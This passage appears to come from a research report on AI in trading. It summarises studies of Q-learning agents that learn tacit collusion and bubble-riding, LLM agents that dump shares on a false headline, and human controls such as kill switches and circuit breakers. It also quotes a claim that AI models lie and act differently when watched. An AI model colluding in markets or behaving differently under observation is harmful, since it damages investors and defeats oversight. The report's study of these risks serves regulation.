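Dou and colleagues compared the agents' profits with two benchmarks. Under competition, each trader maximizes its own profit in the current period. In a cartel, the traders act as one and maximize their joint profit. If each share bought raises the price by $\lambda$, and the asset is worth $v$ instead of its average $\bar v$, each of $I$ traders buys

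$$x_{competition}=\frac{v-\bar v}{(I+1)\lambda} \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{cartel}=\frac{v-\bar v}{2I\lambda}$$

For example, suppose the average value is $10.00, two traders know that this period's asset is worth $10.12, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by a cent.

| Shares bought by each trader | Price | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 (competition) | $10.08 | $16 and $16 |
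| 300 and 300 (cartel) | $10.06 | $18 and $18 |
| 400 and 300 (one breaks ranks) | $10.07 | $20 and $15 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the fast firms' truce. Both traders do better by holding back, but each is tempted to buy more.

The Q-learning agents traded less than they would under competition. With little noise trading, they earned about 10% more than the competitive profit, which is around three-quarters of the way to the cartel's profit. The gain is small because even a perfect cartel of two gains only 12.5% in the example. Dou and colleagues call this collusion, which they define by behavior: the agents earn more than under competition, and each could gain for one period by trading more at the other's expense.

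The extra profit comes from letting less information into the price. In the example, an agent gets three-quarters of the cartel's gain by buying 350 shares. The price then rises only to $10.07, five cents below the asset's value instead of four. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness by how much the informed orders vary compared with the noise traders' orders, and by that measure the example price would be 23% less informative. These figures are only arithmetic for one case. In the simulations, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, but the paper mostly reports the size of these effects relative to a full cartel, so they can't be converted into a loss for any real market. Adding agents, up to nine, generally reduced the extra profit and made prices more accurate.

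The result is mild price decoupling, in which the price moves in the right direction but not far enough. It isn't profit decoupling, because the agents, unlike snipers, make money from knowing what the asset is worth.

### Punishment after a large price move

When noise trading is light, the previous price is a fairly reliable sign of whether everyone held back. Economists have long known that rational traders could use this to sustain collusion. The traders stay cautious as long as the price moves moderately. If it crosses some threshold, they all trade aggressively for a while, which punishes anyone who may have cheated.

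The agents arrived at similar behavior without reasoning about each other. While the agents explored, large orders looked profitable. Once both regularly placed large orders, those orders earned less and their table entries fell. Occasional exploration then raised the entries for small orders in states where the last price move was moderate. When both agents placed small orders, price moves stayed moderate, so the market returned to the same states and small orders again earned good profits. After a large price move, large orders remained the best choice.

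Dou and colleagues tested this by disturbing the market after the agents had finished learning. A surprise noise order equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect. Surprises of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the agents trade more aggressively in the next period, and by similar amounts, which is what a threshold rule would produce. When the researchers forced one agent to trade too much for one period, that agent gained and the other lost. Both then traded aggressively and lost. In another test, the researchers hid the previous price from the agents, and the extra profit disappeared.

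### Caution learned from bad luck

With heavy noise trading, an agent can infer little from the previous price about what the other agent did, and threshold rules stop working. The agents still earned more than they would have under competition, because of a flaw in how they learned.

Suppose a large order is worth $18 on average and a small one $17, and the agent's table has both values right. The agent places a large order just as noise traders are also buying, the price jumps, and the agent loses $200. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and we ignore later profits, the table's entry for the large order falls to $15.82. The agent now prefers the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the error persists. If the noise traders had sold instead and the agent had made $236, the entry would have risen to $20.18. The agent would then have kept choosing large orders, and ordinary results would have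 brought the estimate back toward $18.

Bad luck therefore has a lasting effect on what the agents learn, while good luck doesn't. Large orders are more exposed to both kinds of luck, so the agents learn to avoid them. When all the agents do this, they earn more than if each had learned correctly. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the threshold rules.

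| | Little noise trading | Heavy noise trading |
|---|---|---|
| Response when one agent trades too much | Both trade aggressively in the next period | None |
| Effect of still more noise on the extra profit | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | Rises | Almost none |
| Average profit per agent | About 54 | About 54 |
| Who loses it | Insensitive investors, 108 | Insensitive investors, 88; noise traders, 20 |

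When there are few information-insensitive investors, only learned caution appears, however little noise there is. The market maker then concentrates on accurate pricing, and to protect their information, the agents have to trade so little that noise still dominates the price. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the agents' memory might prevent threshold rules but make learned caution worse.

Similar caution appears in other experiments. Yang (2025), in a discussion also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, cites work in which Q-learning market makers fail to undercut each other's prices. In Yang's own simulations, the same flaw leads Q-learning speculators to attack a currency less often, which avoids some crises.

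### Pushing a price past its value

The agents described so far react to their current state. In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), the same three economists gave them a planning module, which lets them anticipate how their trades will change later opportunities. The market in this paper consists of informed speculators, trend followers, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct prices.

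If good news raised a share's value from $10.00 to $10.50, Hall's value trader would buy below $10.50 and sell above it. The planning agents keep buying together as the price passes $10.50. Trend followers join in as it rises, and the price reaches, say, $11.00. The planning agents then sell to the trend followers, and the price falls back to $10.50. The same scheme works downward after bad news. According to Goldstein, the simpler reactive agents don't produce this pattern.

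This is harder to coordinate than holding back on orders. At $11.00, each agent would do best by selling before the others. If one agent fails to join the buying at the start, no large bubble forms, and the others have little way to punish it. The agents nevertheless developed layered threshold rules that kept them coordinated without communicating. When trend following was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles.

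This experiment shows prices decoupling from fundamentals more clearly than any other in this literature. The researchers set the fundamental value, so they know that the price overshot it. The agents also know the value exactly, and they use it to decide when to join a price rise and to estimate how far the price will eventually fall. This undercuts the idea that prices drift from fundamentals because programs don't know what assets are worth.

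However, the outcome depends on the other traders. In a related study presented at the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) session, the same economists found that AI arbitrageurs could coordinate either to correct a mispriced asset or to ride a bubble and exit together, depending on the market. An experiment that includes strong trend followers shows what could happen in a market that has them, but not how common such markets are.

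### From the laboratory to the exchange

Goldstein argues that these results carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people do. People may behave differently because they are in a laboratory, which an algorithm can't detect. This removes one common objection to experiments. But an agent's table records which actions were profitable in the market where it trained, so its behavior could still change if the real market works differently.

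The length of the training is one reason for doubt. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, the shortest run would take more than three years and the longest about 8,500 years. Yang asks whether real traders train for so long, and whether they could get enough observations before market conditions change. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), which uses similar agents to set retail prices, also describes Q-learning as too slow to learn in a live market.

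Dou and colleagues agree that learning live is impractical, but reply that hedge funds often train their programs in simulated markets first. That solves the problem of time, but agents that two firms trained separately would not have interacted before entering the market, whereas the simulated agents spent millions of periods adapting to each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes the direct test, which is to pair agents from separate training runs and switch off their learning. Collusion would be much more worrying if it persisted under those conditions.

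The agents in the main experiments are also few and nearly identical. The researchers varied them somewhat, such as by giving them different learning speeds or having the market maker use Q-learning too, and the results held. Bigger differences may matter more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a trained Q-learning agent with one built on a large language model in a pricing game. The pair never sustained high prices in ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, while two language-model agents began doing so after an average of 195 rounds. The main experiments also include no human speculators. Slides from Goldstein's talk, published by the ECB, mention early theoretical work suggesting that people may keep an advantage over algorithms in many cases.

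### Is it really collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection has some force for learned caution, which Dou and colleagues admit would not count as collusion under a stricter definition that earlier researchers used. But other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. The lack of an agreement is also why Goldstein thinks the rules on collusion may need to change.

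A more substantial dispute is over whether punishment keeps prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* examined Q-learning agents that set prices for goods. The agents retaliated against any unexpected price, even an increase, which a would-be cartel should welcome. When an opponent did punish undercutting, they continued to undercut it despite permanent punishment. If this is typical, the apparent threats may only be how the agents' learned rules respond to an unfamiliar state.

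This criticism applies somewhat less to the trading agents. They ignored small disturbances, and in numerical tests none of them could gain by slightly changing its strategy. But the disturbances that Dou and colleagues describe all pushed the price in the direction a cheating rival would have. A stricter test would make the price move too little. If the agents also responded to that with aggressive trading, their behavior would be hard to call punishment for cheating.

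Better feedback might also weaken the effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) traced similar behavior to a statistical link that forms between algorithms while they learn, and proved that the link disappears if the algorithms get enough feedback. A trading firm can often estimate afterwards what a larger order would have earned, and an agent that used these estimates would be less likely to give up on large orders after one bad loss. Dou and colleagues' main experiments do not test whether this would eliminate learned caution in their market.

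### More realistic agents

Experiments with other kinds of learning software have given mixed results. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites earlier research in which pricing agents using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, settled closer to competitive prices. But in *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues found that a market maker and a trader could reach collusive prices by an even simpler method, in which each keeps adjusting its strategy in whatever direction increases its wealth. This happened even in very liquid markets with small trades.

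Recent work also studies agents that sell a large holding in pieces, a task real trading programs perform every day. When several agents sell the same asset, each one's sales lower the price the others get, so they can all gain by spacing out their orders. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) attributes better-than-competitive results in this setting to the agents' memory. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) examines how such agents coordinate, since high profits alone don't show that they have learned to punish one another. In market making, by contrast, Wang (2025) reports in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* that agents of different kinds compete without colluding.

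Some learning software already trades in real markets. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. But a firm's use of such software isn't evidence that it colludes, and a program that has learned to trade cautiously would look much like a careful person in an exchange's records. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know which firms use learning agents and compare those firms' order sizes before and after they adopted them.

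## Experiments with traders built on language models

An LLM trading agent can read a news story and judge what it means for a company, which the Q-learning agents can't do. In principle this could tie prices more closely to fundamentals. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets, because professional firms rarely let such agents trade on their own.

### What trading firms let AI do

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that promotes good practice in wholesale markets, published a review, *AI in Trading*, in February 2026. According to Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026), FMSB concluded that firms had built AI into more of their processes but that it did not yet deal with the market autonomously. FMSB describes the use of more advanced AI in these markets as at a relatively early stage.

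Autonomous trading remained limited among UK financial firms, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, which covered a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA on 26 October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, some 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. It also reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide on trades. Only about 100 regulated firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported.

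Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of the capital markets firms in a survey had generative AI in production, with limited autonomy. In November 2026, St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships will keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in this being true.

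Small investors have moved faster. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by AI agents by September 2026. That figure doesn't show how much money the agents control or how often they trade.

### An asset that anyone can value

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put LLM agents into a laboratory market well known for producing bubbles when people trade in it. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash and trades for 30 periods. In each period, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. This price equals the average dividend divided by the interest rate (0.7/0.05), so the fundamental value stays at 14 throughout.

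The researchers ran three markets for each of six models. Every market contained 20 copies of one model, each told to maximize its own profit. For comparison, they ran 19 markets with students, university staff and people recruited online. The table converts the mean squared errors into typical distances from the fundamental value.

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | What the price did |
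|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without crashing |
| People, average price | 20.7 | Large bubble |

When people traded, the average price was typically off by more than the share's value. Every model's error was much smaller, though the older GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4o. When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each model into the same market, the price stayed near 14 in two of three runs. In the other run, a bubble formed but peaked lower than it did with human traders.

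The task favors software because the instructions contain every number needed to calculate the value. Economists have used similar markets since the 1980s, so the design may also be in the models' training data. The results show that good models stick to a value they can calculate, but not that they could value a real company, whose future dividends nobody knows.

### A herding experiment first run on professionals

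In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested a harder case, in which no trader knows the value for certain. They used LLM agents to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to copy what most earlier traders did.

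In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader has a private signal about the value that is right 70% of the time. Eight traders act one after another, and they see each other's trades but not each other's signals. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade. Traders state in advance what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader who would buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one is using the signal, while one who would buy in either case because most others have bought is herding.

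In one version, following the signal always pays best, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. The LLM agents followed both signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, the market maker believes there is probably no news, so it treats most trades as noise and moves the price too little. The traders know there is news, so after several purchases, buying can pay even with a bad signal. The table shows the share of each kind of decision in this version, including figures from a 2026 redraft by Hansen and Lee.

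| | Professionals | LLM agents | LLM agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both signals | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one signal, did not trade on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Traded against the majority whatever the signal | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Same trade on both signals, with no majority to follow | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Did not trade on either signal | 17% | 0% | 0% |

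The professionals herded in only 6% of decisions, so the agents had little room to improve on them. People differed from the agents mainly in how often they stayed out of the market. Staying out also keeps a trader's information out of the price.

The agents avoided herding partly because they ignored useful evidence. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would sell after a bad one. It based those values only on its own signal. With the earlier trades included, the values were 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice after either signal. The agents missed every such opportunity and earned an average of 3.8 units per round. When Hansen and Lee told them in each period whether herding was the best choice, they earned 15.

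General encouragement to make money had much less effect. Hansen and Lee told some agents that they were professional traders trained to maximize profit, and in other runs made the winnings either worthless or worth a million pounds per unit, but the agents' behavior hardly changed. The message about herding is meant to imitate how a firm would tune its trading software, but no firm could know so exactly when copying others would be profitable.

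In the redraft, Hansen and Lee used the measured behavior to simulate markets lasting 100 periods. Prices approached the true value faster with LLM agents than with people, even when half the traders were people. With the agents that could identify when herding was profitable, the median pricing error disappeared even faster, but the average error never disappeared. The final error was 0.13 or less in three-quarters of these runs. In the worst run it was almost 100, the largest possible, because a few wrong signals at the start had led everyone else to ignore better ones.

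Hansen and Lee also changed the colors of the signals, which were originally white and blue. Green for good and red for bad worked just as well. But when the researchers reversed green and red, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade in every decision, even though the instructions explained what each color meant. It had probably picked up this mistake from human writing. The newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as it had before the reversal.

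### The prompt decides whether value matters

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, gave agents strategies instead of general goals. The simulated market had an order book, and every LLM agent used GPT-4o. A short prompt made one agent a value investor who buys undervalued assets and another a momentum trader who follows price trends. Lopez-Lira then varied the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the fundamental value. The value investors tended to buy when the price was below the fundamental value and sell when it was above, while the momentum traders responded less to this gap and more to the recent trend.

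The agents kept following their instructions even when this lost them money. The owner of an LLM agent therefore largely decides whether its trading depends on fundamentals. This fits Hansen and Lee's results, because a prompt that describes how to trade gives the model something specific to do, unlike one that only mentions a job or a love of profit.

Prices in this market did not always move to the share's value of $28. When trading began at $14, the price rose to about $28 within 15 rounds, but when it began at $56, the price stayed far above $28. Lopez-Lira suggests that the agents are better at correcting low prices than high ones. However, two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic, and the rules banned short selling, which is how traders usually bet against an overpriced share. Either could have helped keep the price up.

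### Do better models make the same trades?

Unusual trades by different agents may cancel out if the agents are independent. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested for this independence by asking seven models to trade in 64 situations that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They estimated how each model's trades responded to the gap and subtracted that response. They then measured how closely the remaining parts of the trades moved together for each pair of models across the situations.

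Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one agent's remainder and $\rho$ the average correlation between two agents. The variance of the average remainder of $N$ agents is

$$\text{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first part shrinks as more agents join the market, but the second part stays the same. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the second part, which implies an average correlation of just under one half. By the formula, eight agents together have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent. A thousand agents together still have a variance of about 0.010, compared with almost zero if they were independent.

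The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general benchmarks unrelated to finance. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies would not deal with the main cause of similar behavior.

That conclusion needs more data. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The result on capability rests on 21 pairs that overlap, since each model appears in six of them. The weakest model, with three billion parameters, may have given erratic answers that matched no other model's. A shared remainder also isn't necessarily an error, because two good models may both have read the analysts' opinions correctly.

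### When everyone reads the same commentary

Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market with noise traders. The asset's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value, and the price followed the true value more closely when there were more agents. With no noise traders, the price differed from the true value by an average of $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, but it traded the most cautiously, so it corrected prices more slowly.

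In another test, every agent also received eight pieces of commentary in each round. When the commentary mixed ordinary good and bad news, every order from the agents moved the price toward the share's value. But when all eight pieces claimed that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high, adding agents made the price less accurate. If the price was $100 and the estimate $120, for example, an agent that believed the commentary would consider the share overpriced and sell it. In a market of only LLM agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 68% of orders from the Gemini agents, 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet went in the right direction.

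This is clear price decoupling, but the test was severe. The commentary given to the agents included an instruction to trade on the lower value and no contrary view. The noise traders read nothing, so they couldn't be misled. The experiment included no people, and a market of human investors who had read eight unanimous warnings might have done just as badly.

### One headline and hundreds of sellers

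Wang and Saxena tested newer models with a single false, unsourced headline that a company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. Each model held 300 of the company's shares and saw recent prices, but had no estimate of what the company was worth. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. Nearly every sale was of all 300 shares.

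The models differed more when Wang and Saxena replayed real hoaxes. All three always sold in response to a fake press release from 2000 about Emulex, an American technology company. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in response to a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013, but Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini's response depended on the wording. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers identified the tweet as a hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently memorized the old hoax and could not detect the same trick without the name.

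The researchers then simulated a thinly traded share worth $100. Each agent made one decision every four minutes, matching the response time they had measured for a popular academic design. Value traders were set to buy whenever the price fell below $100. The false headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200. With 300 or more agents, it did so in every run, whichever of the three models the agents used. In one run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, as the value traders caught up with the selling.

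The price also fell too far when the headline was true. When the share's value dropped by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value. The agents were right that the share was worth less, but each sold all its shares without accounting for how many others were selling.

Without any headline, the agents' effect depended on the model. When other traders' sales would have caused a 9.2% crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3% and 400 Gemini agents to 10.8%, while Luna agents had no effect. After the false headline, 400 agents that decided at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

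Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents, about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, could cause such a crash in a market five times as deep. All 1,500 would have to hold the same share and behave like one model. The number also depends on how much the value traders buy, an amount the researchers chose. Doubling that amount prevented every headline crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

Human investors also sell on false news. The original hoax cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, long before language models could trade. The simulation doesn't include human investors reading the headline, so it can't show whether replacing them with LLM agents would make such crashes more likely.

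### Separate signals and shared mistakes

These results are compatible because a crowd's accuracy depends on whether its traders have independent information. If nine agents each trade on an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With a hundred or so agents, the majority is almost always right. If they all read the same signal, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no matter how many agents there are. Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate signal, so trading on those signals brought the price closer to the true value. Wang and Saxena, like Ross and colleagues, gave all the agents the same false story.

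| Study | Models in the simulated market | What the agents knew about value |
|---|---|---|
| Henning and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2, Mistral Large | Enough to calculate it exactly |
| Hansen and Lee | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Nova Pro | A separate, imperfect signal for each agent |
| Lopez-Lira | GPT-4o | Expected dividends and the interest rate |
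| Ross and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash models | An imperfect estimate, with shared commentary in some tests |
| Wang and Saxena | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nothing beyond prices and, in some tests, a shared headline |

Real traders fall somewhere between these extremes. They have some information of their own, but many also follow the same news agencies and prices. The danger depends largely on how much the information of LLM agents would overlap in practice, and the experiments provide no estimate of this.

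None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and the three on individual behavior used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well calculate values more accurately and make fewer mistakes like the one with the colors. They may also be more skeptical, as Luna was about the tweet, although Luna still sold on the fake press release. Better reasoning could also create a new problem. Hansen and Lee's agents avoided herding because they tended not to use other people's trades. A model that learned to use them might behave more like the agents that knew when herding was profitable, whose prices were usually very accurate but occasionally disastrously wrong. Hansen and Lee warn that results from today's models may not predict how later ones behave.

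The BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in *Project Logos*, which the BIS announced on 4 June 2026. Some asset managers in the simulation will follow fixed rules and others will use language models, and the project will compare how they divide money between investments under the same conditions. The researchers want to see how the language models interpret information, how they respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project page lists the work as ongoing and gives no results.

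## Human oversight: what controls exist and how they have performed

The snipers in London usually won their races by a few millionths of a second, so nobody could have approved each order. People can instead control trading software by testing it and setting its limits before trading starts, by watching it and switching it off while it trades, or by writing rules that pause the market automatically when prices move too far.

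### Limits set before trading starts

The main American rule for firms is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Some brokers had been letting customers use their exchange connections to send orders straight to the market without any check. The rule requires brokers to run every order through controls before it reaches the market. The controls must reject any order that exceeds a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it repeats an earlier one.

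The SEC's market access rule lets each broker choose its own numerical limits, which protect the market only if they are sensible and the software enforces them. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, whose software didn't enforce the firm's limit.

EU law is more detailed. Under the RTS 6 technical standards, in force since January 2018, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, cap the size and value of its orders, and block orders at prices too far from the market. Its systems must handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the past six months. After an algorithm has executed a preset number of times, it must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At the rate Knight's router was trading, a cap of 10,000 trades would have stopped it in about seven seconds.

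People can also override a limit that works. In August 2013 a fault at Goldman Sachs sent out about 16,000 wrongly priced options orders within minutes. Some of the bank's automatic blocks engaged, but an employee lifted them. Exchanges canceled many of the trades, which held the loss to $38 million.

Software that learns is harder to test than hand-written rules, which a programmer can read. A test of a neural network shows only how it responds to the cases tested. Hall cites an image classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for people to see. A tiny change in market prices might similarly turn a trading program's "buy" into a "strong sell", and its manager would struggle to tell whether the program had made an error or found something real. Simplified explanations of the network offer limited help, because one explanation can fit several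 networks that behave differently. Hall would hold the manager responsible for any harm caused by choosing the complicated model over a simpler one.

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, expects firms to retest algorithms after material changes, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). This approach suits software that programmers update occasionally, but a Q-learning agent that keeps learning changes its table of estimated action values after every trade. Its owner would have to decide how much change counts as material.

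### Monitoring and kill switches

RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them, and to have a kill switch that immediately cancels an algorithm's unfilled orders.

An alert that takes five seconds is too slow for a mini flash crash. When sterling fell in 2016, it would have left people about half a minute to respond, hardly enough to work out what was happening. It would have been fast enough at Knight or Citigroup, but staff there didn't act on the warnings they already had, so faster alerts would probably have made little difference.

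A kill switch doesn't undo trades already made. If Knight's positions had built up evenly, stopping the router after one minute would still have left the firm with about $78 million of unwanted shares to sell, though that is far less than $3.5 billion. A kill switch can also hurt other traders, because a market maker that cancels its orders removes offers they were relying on. This happened in 2010, when many firms' systems paused at once. The kill switch is therefore best suited to a fault at one firm, and is riskier when many firms are reacting to the same alarming price move.

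Hall argued in 2024 that nobody can make learning algorithms fully predictable, so each needs internal stop limits as well as outside human oversight with a kill switch. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has since compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). If she is right, an agent's good behavior in tests and under supervision is weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

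Safety engineers often picture such defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. *From latent risk to market collapse* (Haynes, 2026) applies this model to the 2010 crash, treating circuit breakers, firms' risk controls, liquidity monitoring, regulators and human intervention as the slices. The model also describes Citigroup's error well, since a failed data feed, a missing limit and an absent team all mattered. But it is easy to fit the model to any accident afterwards, and in 2010 one of these defenses may have worked, because the E-mini stopped falling at the five-second pause.

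### Price bands and market-wide halts

Circuit breakers are preset rules that stop trading when prices move too far. People choose the thresholds in advance, and software applies them. American shares have two main kinds:

| Rule | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, large companies | 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the market stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
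| Price band, most other companies | 10% above or below the same average | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | The same |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Trading stops for the day |

The price bands are wider for shares under $3 and for many shares near the close. The Level 1 and Level 2 circuit breakers don't halt trading after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

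If a large company's shares have averaged $10 over the last five minutes, nobody can trade them below $9.50 or above $10.50. This rules out trades like those in Accenture at a penny. But the bands do little to stop mini flash crashes. Those in the study by Golub and colleagues averaged 2.45%, so most would fit inside a 5% band. The band also follows the price, so a share that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would never touch the edge, although it would lose more than a third of its value in an hour.

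The US rules for market-wide trading halts date from 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they had stopped trading on only one day, in October 1997.

### The four halts of March 2020

In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 7% during the trading day four times, and each time trading in all US stocks stopped for 15 minutes.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | S&P 500 at the close |
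|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and market participants reviewed these halts and concluded in 2021 that the system had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The first conclusion is well supported, since every exchange stopped and restarted trading as planned and the index never reached the 13% level. The calming effect is harder to establish because nobody can observe the same days without a halt, and the exchanges were judging rules they run themselves.

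On three of the four days the index closed lower than it had been when the halt began. Investors were learning that much of the economy would shut down, and a pause shouldn't prevent prices from reflecting such news, so the lower closes don't show that the halts failed. The halts are also weak evidence about fast trading. On 16 March trading stopped one second after the opening because investors had decided overnight that shares were worth much less.

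### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt can encourage the selling it is meant to stop, because traders may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a trader can sell now at a discount $d$, expects to lose $L$ if a halt begins first, and puts the chance of a halt at $p$. Selling now is better if

$$pL>d$$

If $L$ is 4% and $d$ is 0.5%, the trader sells once $p$, the chance of a halt, exceeds 12.5%. The sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which raises $p$ for other traders.

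In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modeled a market with optimists, who borrow to buy shares, and pessimists. Optimists can't reduce their debts during a halt, so they sell as one approaches, and the price falls toward what pessimists will pay. In the model, the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to cross it. Subrahmanyam developed an early version of this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

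In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the pause came about 12 minutes after the opening, and the index reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that day, its fourth in operation. Because the two thresholds were so close, anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly. But the market was also falling for other reasons, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed to the fall.

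Taiwan limited how far each share's price could move in a day. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices there accelerated significantly toward the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated toward the lower one.

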